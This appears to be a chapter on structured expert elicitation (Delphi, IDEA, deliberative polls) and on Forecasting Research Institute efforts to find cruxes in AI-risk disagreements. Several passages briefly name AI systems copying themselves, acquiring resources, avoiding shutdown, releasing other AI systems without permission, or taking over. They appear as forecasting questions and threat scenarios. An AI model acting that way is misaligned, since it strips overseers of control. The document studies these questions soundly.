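It is harder to distinguish learning from conformity. A panellist who sees only a median may reasonably infer that the others know something, but can't check what it is. One test is to show reasons to some panels and only figures to others. If people are learning from each other's arguments, the panels that see reasons should improve more.

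In Dalkey's version of this test, students in one group wrote down their reasons if their second answers fell outside the middle half of the first-round answers. The team summarised these reasons and circulated them before the third round. A control group saw only figures. Circulating the reasons didn't make the answers more accurate or increase the improvement between rounds. In an earlier experiment that also circulated reasons, but had no control group, accuracy peaked in the second round and then declined.

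Experts might still gain from each other's reasons. Dalkey's students had only opinions to share, not evidence, and he noted that hard information might work differently. A specialist could, for example, tell the panel that most hospitals have already installed a certain repair, which is the kind of evidence the students lacked.

In another test, Bolger and colleagues made the majority's view uninformative by simulating the rest of the panel. They first collected answers and reasons from 30 people on ten yes-or-no forecasting questions. Another 252 people then answered the same questions, saw a selection of the earlier responses, and could change their answers. Two-thirds of the responses each person saw disagreed with their initial answer, whatever it was. The simulated panels had between 7 and 19 members, including the participant. In some panels, everyone on the same side gave the same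 reason, and in others they gave three different reasons.

Participants changed just over one in ten of their answers, even in the conditions where they changed the most, whereas they would have changed most of them if they had simply followed the majority. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but those who were less confident at the start did not. Neither panel size nor the variety of reasons had a detectable effect on accuracy, and changes for the better roughly cancelled out changes for the worse.

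The reasons may have helped people a little despite that result, but not enough for the group to gain. On eight of the ten questions, most people were right to begin with, so more people could switch from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. If 65 out of 100 people start with the right answer and five switch in each direction, the number who are right stays at 65, but 14% of those who were wrong have changed their minds, compared with 8% of those who were right.

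On one question, changes for the worse substantially outnumbered changes for the better. Bolger and colleagues point out that the best available arguments may favour an outcome that doesn't happen. This can also happen to a release panel, so a single wrong forecast doesn't prove that its members reasoned badly.

Real Delphi panels tend to change their answers much more than these participants did. Yes-or-no questions may partly explain the difference, because they don't allow small changes. Panellists may also care more about the views of colleagues than about those of strangers online. The experiment therefore can't rule out conformity in a panel whose members recognise each other's arguments despite the anonymity.

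In *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total. They concluded that the effect of social influence on accuracy depends on the combination of how far influence is concentrated in a few people and how the initial estimates are distributed. A coordinator who reports only the median gives nobody special influence, but can't control the initial estimates.

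### Political opponents and factual questions

Unlike the students Dalkey asked about the number of telephones in Africa, people in a release dispute often have a stake in the answer, and they may discuss it mainly with colleagues who agree with them. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, tested whether exchanging estimates still works under such conditions. They asked American partisans factual questions with political overtones, such as how much unemployment had changed under President Obama. Each group contained only Republicans or only Democrats, and members could revise their answers after seeing the others' answers. The two experiments had 2,240 participants, according to Inverse.

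George Washington University reported in *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019) that individual answers became 35% more accurate, although each party's groups might have been expected to reinforce their own bias. The two parties' answers also moved closer together, even though neither party had seen the other's. This can happen if the parties start on opposite sides of the truth. If the right answer is 10 and they begin at 6 and 16, both can move towards 10 independently. Dalkey's results with students suggest that a group's average shifts towards the truth when its more accurate members hold firm while the others move.

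These groups passed both the convergence and accuracy tests, but the questions had factual answers and the participants had a reason to get them right. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023), a survey of such research, notes that they were paid according to the accuracy of their estimates. Becker cautioned that more research was needed on groups that want to stir up controversy.

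Payment may change what people report as well as how hard they think. In *Do you really believe that?*, an experiment on global warming and on race and crime, about 15% of Republicans strongly rejected the statement that temperatures had risen over the past century. About 30% of Democrats strongly rejected a link between the racial make-up of an area and its crime rate. When participants gave estimates and earned money for accuracy, these extreme groups did not appear. Some apparent factual disagreement may therefore be people expressing loyalty to a side.

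A release panel could pay for accurate forecasts of events in the next few months, but not of a catastrophe in 2100, because nobody could collect the reward in time. If two camps give similar forecasts on the paid questions but very different ones for 2100, they may really disagree about the long term, or one of them may be exaggerating.

The form of the answers matters too. In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity*, participants judged whether news items were true and then exchanged their judgments, either as probabilities or as a simple true or false. Exchanging probabilities made the judgments more accurate and significantly reduced the difference between Republicans and Democrats. Probabilities may allow more learning because a true-or-false answer doesn't distinguish somebody who is 55% sure from somebody who is 95% sure. A release panel whose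 members say only "safe" or "unsafe" probably loses the same information about confidence.

### Policy attitudes and the America in One Room experiment

Because release decisions also involve values, experiments on policy attitudes are relevant. In the best-known one, held in Dallas in September 2019, 523 Americans spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes how they read balanced briefing materials, talked in small groups with a moderator, and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. They answered the same survey before and after. *How Polarized is America . . . Really?*, by Dennis, Fishkin and colleagues, reports that the participants were registered voters from 47 states and that a control group of 844 people answered the questions without attending.

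Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that Democrats and Republicans were far apart on 26 of 49 policy proposals before a weekend of deliberation. Afterwards they had moved closer on 22 of the 26, and on 19 of these the change was statistically significant. The researchers also report a large fall in hostility between the parties' supporters.

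News events probably didn't cause these changes, since the control group lived through the same news. But the participants got the briefings, the experts, the moderators and the company of strangers all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. It also can't show whether people changed their beliefs or their values. A participant might soften on immigration after learning that it costs less than they had thought, or after getting to know an immigrant in their small group, and would give the same survey answer in either case.

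The Dallas results don't necessarily contradict the evidence Dalkey mentioned that personal values barely converge after feedback. A weekend of conversation gives participants much more to consider than a median does, and some of the changes in opinion may have been about facts rather than values.

The researchers surveyed both groups again about a year later. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues found significant differences in voting intention between the participants and the control group. But PolicyEd (2022), a teaching resource, says the participants moderated their views in the short run and ultimately returned to their old ones. They may have been conforming to the people around them in Dallas, or a year among their usual friends and news sources may have undone what they had learned. A committee that voted on the Monday after such a weekend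 would benefit from the convergence, but its members might no longer support the decision a year later.

### A public event about AI risk

A survey at Harvard in March 2026 shows how a single event can change estimates of AI risk, though it had no control group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's answers before and after the event. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. At the event, he spoke for about 13 minutes and then had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments. The audience also asked questions.

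The survey asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if its development goes largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same band. The group's average confidence also rose.

About 180 people attended, and 129 of them completed the first survey. Forty of those, almost a third, did not complete the second. Because the comparison uses the same 89 people both times, the departures can't have produced the rise as they did in the example of the 20 panellists. But the people who left may have reacted differently from those who stayed. To cancel out the rise across all 129, those 40 would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 percentage points on average. That would be a big change for this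 audience, most of whom didn't change their estimates.

It is less clear why people changed their estimates. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between higher estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. But an eloquent speaker could produce the same link with a weak argument. The researchers acknowledge that people may also have felt social pressure to report a higher risk, which anonymous polling reduces but can't remove.

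The most interesting result for a release panel is that hearing the same discussion opened a gap between newcomers' and experts' estimates. Before the event, familiarity with the subject made no significant difference to people's estimates. Afterwards, people who knew less gave higher estimates than those who knew more. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, although ten people are too few to establish a trend.

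The experts may have kept their estimates because they had heard the arguments before, in which case the newcomers were catching up on information. Or the newcomers may have been easier to persuade. A second audience listening to an equally persuasive sceptic would have helped to distinguish these explanations. If the newcomers in that audience had lowered their estimates by a similar amount, the choice of speaker would have mattered more than the strength of the evidence.

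## Accuracy tests of the IDEA protocol

Nobody can yet say whether the Harvard audience was right to become more worried about AI. Researchers have tested the IDEA protocol mostly on questions that resolved within a year, so they could check whether the private estimates people made after discussion were more accurate than the ones they made before it.

### The four steps and the four-part question

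The twelve security specialists in the Delphi example could use IDEA to estimate how many hospitals criminals will break into. In the Investigate step, each specialist researches the question and answers it in private. They may consult anyone outside the panel, but not each other. The coordinator then sends everyone a graph of all the answers under code names. In the Discuss step, a facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the number so high or so low. Each specialist then gives a second private answer in the Estimate step, and an analyst averages the second answers in the Aggregate step.

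Each answer has four parts, in this order:

1. the lowest plausible number of hospitals
2. the highest plausible number
3. a best guess
4. the specialist's confidence, usually between 50% and 100%, that the true number lies between the first two

Hemming and colleagues explain in their practical guide that the best guess comes third because people who start with one tend to stay close to it. Those who start with the limits have to consider the evidence for extreme values.

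One specialist may give a range with 60% confidence and another with 90%, so the analyst rescales all the ranges to the same level, typically 80% or 90%:

lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

B is the best guess, L and U are the specialist's own lower and upper limits, C is the stated confidence and S is the common level. If a specialist's best guess is 10, with a range of 6 to 18 and 60% confidence, the 80% range runs from 10 − 4 × 80/60, or about 4.7, to 10 + 8 × 80/60, or about 20.7. If the stated confidence were 90%, the 80% range would be narrower, from about 6.4 to 17.1. If a lower limit is below zero, the analyst sets it to zero, because the number of hospitals can't be negative.

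The guide cites research in which people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level and the analyst rescaled the range afterwards, though it would be simpler to ask everyone for an 80% range.

The formula assumes that the width of a range is proportional to confidence, which is only roughly true. If the first specialist's uncertainty followed a bell curve, an 80% range would be about 1.5 times as wide as a 60% range, but the formula makes it only 1.33 times as wide. According to the guide, such errors are acceptable because the rescaled ranges are mainly an aid to discussion, and specialists can correct them in the second round.

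For the probability of a single event, people using IDEA give only a lowest probability, a highest probability and a best guess. The protocol omits the fourth part because it would require them to say how confident they were in their own degree of belief.

### Four years of geopolitical forecasts

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, started a forecasting tournament for five university teams, one of which used IDEA. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues) analyses that team's results over four years. In groups of about ten, 150 people, from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts, answered at least one of 155 questions. One question asked whether the Turkish government would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before April 2013.

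The tournament used the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible. For a yes-or-no question, the score is twice the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. A 70% forecast scores 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it doesn't.

Most participants who changed their minds after the discussion moved towards the actual outcome. Among those who answered at least four questions, about three-quarters had a better average Brier score in the second round. About two-thirds were better calibrated, which means, for example, that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. These fractions don't show how large the improvements were.

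The discussions would have been less useful if they had led members to share the same mistakes. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, another analysis of geopolitical forecasts, reports that members' answers became only modestly less independent, and that the gain in group accuracy made up for this. Hanea, Wintle and colleagues (2016), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, found that IDEA also performed well compared with a simple average of forecasts and a prediction market, in which traders bet on events. Some of their results weren't statistically significant, and they thought the study might have been too small to detect some important effects.

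It is harder to show that the discussion caused the improvement. Participants who commented more, and who shared and read more material, had better scores, but they may have been more diligent people who might have forecast well without any discussion. The study also had no control group that answered twice without discussion.

Participants' ranges narrowed in the second round, but the most active participants didn't have noticeably narrower ranges than the others. Hanea and colleagues therefore suspect that people became more confident from seeing each other's ranges rather than from the discussion. If so, members of a release panel could become surer of their estimates without learning anything new about the model.

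### Forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef

The reef study more clearly separates the effect of pooling from the effect of the second round. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) recruited 76 people, including marine conservationists, fisheries managers and epidemiologists. The participants answered 14 questions about the months ahead, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, divers would count at a particular reef. Monitoring agencies later supplied the answers to 13. The elicitation took place by conference call and email over five weeks. After the first round, the researchers randomly assigned the participants to eight groups of nine or ten, and 58 completed both rounds.

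To compare questions with different units, the researchers put the answers to each question on a scale from the lowest best guess to the highest. Their error score is zero for a perfect answer and at most about 0.3. If the true answer is at the bottom of the scale, a score of 0.042 means an answer was off by about 10% of the scale's length, and 0.027 means it was off by about 6%.

| | First round | Second round |
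|---|---|---|
| Median error, individuals | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Median error, groups | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Share of true answers inside the groups' 80% ranges | 69% | 77% |

Pooling alone reduced the median error from 0.042 to 0.031. The second round reduced the groups' error by a further 0.004, so pooling accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total improvement. A committee with no time for discussion could get most of this benefit by averaging private first estimates.

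Pooling did not improve calibration. In the first round, individuals' ranges and groups' ranges both contained the true answer 69% of the time, although they should have contained it 80% of the time. After the discussion, the groups' ranges contained it 77% of the time and were no wider. But with 13 questions, that increase means the typical group's ranges contained ten true answers instead of nine.

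Six of the eight groups became more accurate in the second round, and the other two became less accurate. Among the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 improved their overall accuracy. But when a group's average changed, it moved closer to the truth only about 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. The overall improvement therefore depended more on how far some answers moved than on how often they moved in the right direction.

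Participants typically changed only three of their 13 best guesses between rounds, and Hemming and colleagues saw little evidence of social pressure from the group. Dropout doesn't explain the improvement, because the comparison of groups used only people who completed both rounds. Those who left had been about as accurate in the first round as those who stayed.

The reef study had no control group either, so some participants may have improved because they looked at the questions again. Dalkey's students did not consistently improve when they answered again without feedback, but the reef participants had several weeks between rounds. News reports of coral bleaching began to appear during that time, and most participants raised their estimates on the bleaching question. They could have learned about it without talking to their group.

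The study also gives reason not to choose panellists by reputation. Neither years of experience nor participants' ratings of their own expertise correlated meaningfully with accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not among those whom colleagues had recommended. The average of all 58 people's estimates was no more accurate than that of a typical group of five to nine.

### Questions that experts read differently

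The agencies that collected the reef data had checked the questions for clarity, but the first answers to two of the 14 varied widely, apparently because participants had read them differently. One asked how many reefs would show bleaching, and the other asked on how many days the water would be warmer than 28°C. Two people who expected the same temperatures could give very different answers to the second question, because one might count every day on which the water passed 28°C at some point, while the other might count only days with an average above 28°C.

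The facilitator clarified both questions before the discussion. Part of the first-round disagreement was therefore about what the questions meant, even among people answering a factual question about a thermometer. Participants said the graphs helped them notice that they might have misread a question.

One extreme answer can distort a group's average, as it did on the starfish question in the practical guide's example. All but one person in the group expected 0.5 starfish or fewer per two-minute survey, but the remaining answer was so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the correct figure of 0.14.

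The group didn't need discussion to get this improvement, because the median would have been 0.5 or lower from the start. But discussion could reveal why somebody was an outlier. One participant, who seems to have mixed up two quantities, mentioned the percentage of coral cover, apologised and changed their answer from 60 to 0.6. Another lowered their guess to 4 after realising that they had the reef's location wrong. An outlier might also have been the only person with good information, and taking the median would have ignored that person too.

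Such slips also affect the error scores. One best guess was 60, so the scale for the starfish question spanned at least 60 starfish, and an answer of 0.5 counts as missing the truth by less than 1% of that scale. On that question, the score mainly measures whether people corrected gross mistakes and is a poor measure of whether they became better at estimating starfish numbers.

The repliCATS project used IDEA to predict whether published research findings would replicate, meaning that other researchers repeating the study would get the same result. A release panel makes a similar judgment when it considers whether somebody else running a laboratory's safety tests would get the same results. Forecasters first have to agree on what counts as the same result. Suppose a teaching method raised test scores by ten points in the original study and by three in the repeat. One forecaster might call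 this a success because scores rose again, and another a failure because the effect was much smaller. Two people who both expected a three-point rise could then put the chance of replication at 90% and 10%.

Neither Hanea and colleagues nor Hemming and colleagues measured how much of the first-round spread came from ambiguous wording. A panel could measure this by asking for an extra estimate after clarifying the question and before sharing any evidence. For example, suppose six security specialists first answer 20, 30, 40, 200, 250 and 300 hospitals. The first three counted only attacks that disrupt patient care, while the others included every stolen password. After they all agree to count only attacks that disrupt care, the last three change their answers to 30, 50 and 80. The highest answer drops from 15 times the lowest to four times. Clarifying the definition caused this drop, and evidence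 about hospitals might reduce the remaining difference.

### Opposed camps and questions of value

The geopolitical and reef studies scored answers against known outcomes. Neither measured how far apart opposed camps were before and after discussion, or included questions about values. In the reef study, random assignment would also have spread any existing camps across the eight groups. The results therefore provide modest support for IDEA on accuracy, but almost no evidence on whether it reduces polarization.

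The restriction to facts is deliberate. In *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) list confusing values with facts as one of the serious problems with conventional methods. But a panellist can still exaggerate a probability out of worry, as reviewer B did by reporting 1.2% instead of 0.4%, and part of that exaggeration would remain in the group's average.

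Hanea and colleagues say it is not yet known whether their findings hold in groups whose members want status or guard information. Both are likely in a release dispute. A laboratory employee may know about test results they aren't allowed to share. A critic who has campaigned against the release may be reluctant to lower an estimate, although doing so in a private second answer is easier than doing so publicly.

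Release panels also have less evidence to draw on. Participants in the reef study could consult past monitoring data, and some seem to have just extended the trend. Hemming and colleagues question how well that approach would work if conditions departed sharply from the past. The same doubt applies to forecasts about a model that can do things no earlier model could.

### Why consensus can hide a crux

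In 2018 Hemming and colleagues noted that policies of the International Union for Conservation of Nature and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called for consensus in group judgments. The studies of IDEA didn't test whether it finds cruxes better than a consensus procedure, but there are good reasons to think it might.

Suppose four members of a panel put the chance of serious misuse at 2% and four put it at 20%. If they have to agree on a figure, they may settle on 10%, which none of them believes, and readers of their report would not know the panel was split. IDEA's average of 11% would hide the split too. However, organisers who follow the practical guide also publish everyone's final estimates, which would reveal it.

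The ranges help show which differences are worth pursuing. If one panellist says 2% with a range of 1% to 25%, and another says 20% with a range of 1% to 40%, each range includes the other's best guess, so they may just be very unsure. If their ranges are instead 1% to 4% and 12% to 30%, neither range includes the other's best guess, so they probably rely on different evidence or assumptions. A facilitator with limited time should start with the second kind of difference. Narrow ranges don't make the panellists more credible, though, since Hanea and colleagues found little reason to think that more confident forecasters were more accurate.

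When the facilitator asks what could make the probability so high, the panellist who gave 20% might answer that criminals will remove the model's safeguards within days. That belief may be a crux, and the second private estimate is a rough way to check. If an engineer shows the panel that removing the safeguards would take months, and the panellist still says 20%, the safeguards were probably not the crux. If the estimate falls to 5%, they probably mattered, because the panellist could have kept the old figure without defending it. In a group that has to reach consensus, the panellist might have lowered the estimate just to end the meeting.

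## Projects that searched for cruxes about AI risk

A facilitator using IDEA may come across a crux while asking panellists to explain their numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute began searching directly for cruxes after a tournament in which experts and generalists argued for four months and ended about as far apart as they started.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts on a particular threat, such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants deliberated in four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

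The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a wider category of AI catastrophes, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. The two groups were much closer on near-term questions. For example, experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters in 2035.

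Critics offered several explanations for the lack of convergence. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction from AI and couldn't absorb them in a few months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant noticed that people commented less as the tournament went on. Another came across nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

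### How the 2023 project looked for cruxes

The institute's next project gave fewer people more time to consider one question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

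The organisers recruited eleven sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the concerned camp, they wanted eleven people who would put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, suggested the first candidates. The organisers then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field.

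For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other camp, in which the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. A moderator usually joined them to ask follow-up questions. The sceptics had extra reading on the case for concern, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

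The participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidate cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. Every two weeks, the organisers picked about eleven of the most promising, turned them into forecasting questions, and gave participants roughly ten minutes for each. Participants estimated the chance of a yes and the risk of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers then calculated the risk if the answer was no. For example, someone who puts the risk at 20%, gives a yes a 50% chance, and would raise their risk estimate to 30% after a yes must lower it to 10% after a no.

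These quick rounds covered 33 questions. The organisers then wrote more rigorous versions of the best ideas, and participants spent about an hour on each of four questions. Most of the 250 ideas never received a forecast, so the organisers may have passed over a strong crux.

### Who moved, and why

The concerned camp's drop from 25% to 20% was fairly consistent, since six of the eleven lowered their estimates and none raised them. The sceptics' rise from 0.10% to 0.12% was inconsistent, with five raising their estimates and four lowering them, and their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. It is therefore hard to say that the sceptics moved towards the other camp.

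Some of the change in the concerned camp's estimates had little to do with the discussions. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were starting to react to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a coordinated slowdown of AI research now seemed more likely. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason. The project had no comparison group that followed the same news without taking part, so nobody can say how much the discussions contributed.

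The reaction to GPT-4 also gave the organisers a rare chance to compare what people said would change their minds with what did. Concerned participants often predicted that particular policies would barely change their estimates, yet a few changed their estimates substantially when policymakers merely began to pay attention. Rosenberg and colleagues consider the two inconsistent, although they don't directly contradict each other, since a general change of mood is different from a particular law. This is a reason to be careful with the rest of the results, which depend on people's predictions about their own reactions.

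The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* that December. Its subtitle refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration", whereas the 2024 report referred to its "potential and pitfalls".

### The best shared crux

The question expected to do most to bring the camps together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, formerly ARC Evals, is an organisation that tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. Matching each sceptic with each concerned participant gives 121 pairs. For 49 of them, a version of this question was expected to reduce disagreement more than any other question resolving by 2030. The next most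 successful question ranked first for only seven pairs.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
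| Risk if they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If evaluators found the abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than they do now, because Yael would become more worried and Blake would hardly react. They would disagree less only if the evaluators found nothing. Using a compromise probability of 22% that evaluators would find the abilities, the institute expects answering the question to reduce their disagreement by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point.

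Even that small gain depends on whose forecast about the evaluators is right. If Blake's 15% is the correct chance of a yes, the gap should shrink on average to about 20.9 points. If Yael's 31.5% is correct, it should stay at 22.7. So this is a shared crux in good part because the camps disagree about how the tests will turn out. The median sceptic would react more strongly to a yes than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance of one.

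The concerned participants disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer, while others thought it would be mildly reassuring, because evaluators would have caught the problem by 2030 and governments might respond. Their median estimate if the answer was yes was 25%, the same as at the start of the project, although some individual estimates rose and others fell.

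Some of the difference may also come from how people interpret the criteria. One sceptic, under the alias James, pointed out that a model could have all three abilities in a very weak form and still count as a yes. On LessWrong, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found the criteria confusing and thought that one version would take a team of human engineers to meet if the model was built for specialised hardware. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may picture a model that resists a government's efforts to turn it off, while a sceptic pictures one that barely meets the criteria. They would then give different estimates after a yes, even if they would react identically to the same event.

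The answers also depended on how long people thought about them. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, compared with 25% in the one-hour version, which was worded slightly differently. Another question asked about two AI disasters within three years, the second worse than the first. The median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe if this happened at 37% after ten minutes and 17% after an hour, so the same event went from being a reason for more concern to a reason for less. Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%.

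### Questions that mattered to only one camp

The most informative questions for the concerned camp were mainly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. For the sceptics, they were about lethal technology and AI systems that had visibly sought power. The table gives median forecasts for a few of the questions. "Risk" is the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens.

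| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Experts have a solution to alignment that should work in theory | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
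| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% | 10% | 0.10% |

The testing question shows that searching for cruxes by looking for big differences can mislead. The camps were 70 percentage points apart on whether the United States would require testing, one of their largest empirical disagreements, but the answer would not have changed the median forecast of catastrophe in either camp. The concerned camp's median was 21% whether or not the government required tests. The same was true of several other popular topics, including whether AI would speed up American economic growth and whether it would become a partisan issue.

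Each camp's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably assuming that if people who reason well had changed their minds by 2030, something must have happened to justify it, rather than planning simply to defer to their peers. Participants didn't extend the same trust to the other camp. If the alignment researchers became less worried, seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question would leave their own estimates unchanged.

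An answer could therefore widen the disagreement between the camps. If the alignment researchers don't change their minds, a concerned participant such as Riley, who starts at 30%, would rise to about 34%, while the sceptic Claire would stay close to zero. A release committee could have the same problem if it asked a laboratory's own safety team to settle a dispute, because only people who trust the team would give its verdict much weight.

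Over a longer period, the camps disagreed strongly about economic growth. The median forecast for the chance of a year of more than 15% global growth by 2070 was 43% among the concerned and 2% among the sceptics. For the concerned camp, this question was more informative than any resolving by 2030. But ten participants said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some took rapid growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was on its way.

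### Combining several questions

No single question accounted for much of the dispute, but people might still change their views considerably if several surprising things happened together. The project didn't measure by how much, because it asked participants about only one event at a time. Adding up the separate effects would be a mistake, since the events overlap. For example, if AI systems write and release other AI systems without permission, evaluators will probably also find dangerous abilities.

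The institute's Conditional Trees project, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, addresses this problem by arranging questions in a branching tree. AI experts proposed the questions and forecast the answers, and the project aimed to build the tree that would be most informative about AI risk. For example, suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 25% and sees a 25% chance that evaluators will find dangerous abilities by 2030. The forecaster puts the risk at 34% if they do and 22% if they don't. If evaluators do find such abilities, the forecaster sees an even chance that governments will halt further development. The risk would fall to 20% with a halt and rise to 48% without one.

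In this example, a halt matters a great deal if evaluators have found something, but might make little difference if they have found nothing. A list of separate questions would average the two situations and could make the halt look unimportant. However, each extra level doubles the number of branches. Forecasters soon have to imagine combinations of events they have never thought about, and even the single conditional forecasts of 2023 proved unstable.

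### Agreement over a thousand years

One participant suggested asking about outcomes other than extinction and collapse. The resulting survey added the death of half the population and a severe fall in human wellbeing. The median concerned participant put the chance of at least one such outcome within a thousand years at 40%, and the median sceptic put it at 30%. They expected the harm at very different times:

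| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

The sceptics' figures add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.

Both camps thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned camp 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned camp's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

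In follow-up interviews, sceptics said that a few important tasks might need people long after AI could do the rest, as happened with self-driving cars. They also expected machines to take longer to gain physical skills than mental ones. Finally, they thought a society with powerful AI might decide not to use it widely. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance of happening by 2100, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

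Rosenberg and colleagues take the survey as substantial evidence that disagreement shrinks over longer periods and with a broader range of bad outcomes. The longer period seems to account for more of the reduction. Before 2100, the camps are 27 percentage points apart on the broad set of outcomes, slightly more than the 20 points between their final estimates of existential catastrophe. In relative terms, though, broadening the outcomes reduces the disagreement a lot. The concerned camp's estimate is about five times the sceptics' for the broad set, but more than 150 times for existential catastrophe.

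Agreement about the year 3000 is of limited use to a committee deciding on a release this year. It may help to know that the sceptics take bad outcomes seriously, and that several of them called their own low estimates worryingly high. But if they expect most of the danger after 2100, they may reasonably think there is time to learn from today's releases, while the concerned camp does not.

### Why the camps still disagreed

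Critics attributed the tournament's results to people having too little time or not understanding the arguments. That explanation looks weaker after the 2023 project, in which each camp could summarise the other's case well. The sceptics also spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned participants and changed their views less. However, people can summarise an argument without seeing why others find it convincing. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group.

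The choice of participants is harder to rule out. The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, so the results may not apply to people with moderate views. The funder's staff also influenced who represented the concerned camp. With 22 people, a different selection could have produced a different list of cruxes, and most of the questions were too close to rank with confidence. But the organisers also looked for people who were collaborative and explained themselves well, which should have made agreement easier.

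Different expectations about the long run explain more of the disagreement, and the thousand-year survey supports this explanation. But they don't explain why the two camps expect similar outcomes on different timescales, one within decades and the other over centuries.

Part of the answer may be that the camps trust different kinds of argument. A concerned participant using the alias Teshi described two styles of reasoning. Sceptics list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five such steps and each has a 50% chance, the risk is about 3%. Concerned people list everything that would have to go right for humanity to survive, and the same numbers then give about a 3% chance of survival, or a 97% risk. The result therefore depends on which outcome a person treats as the default.

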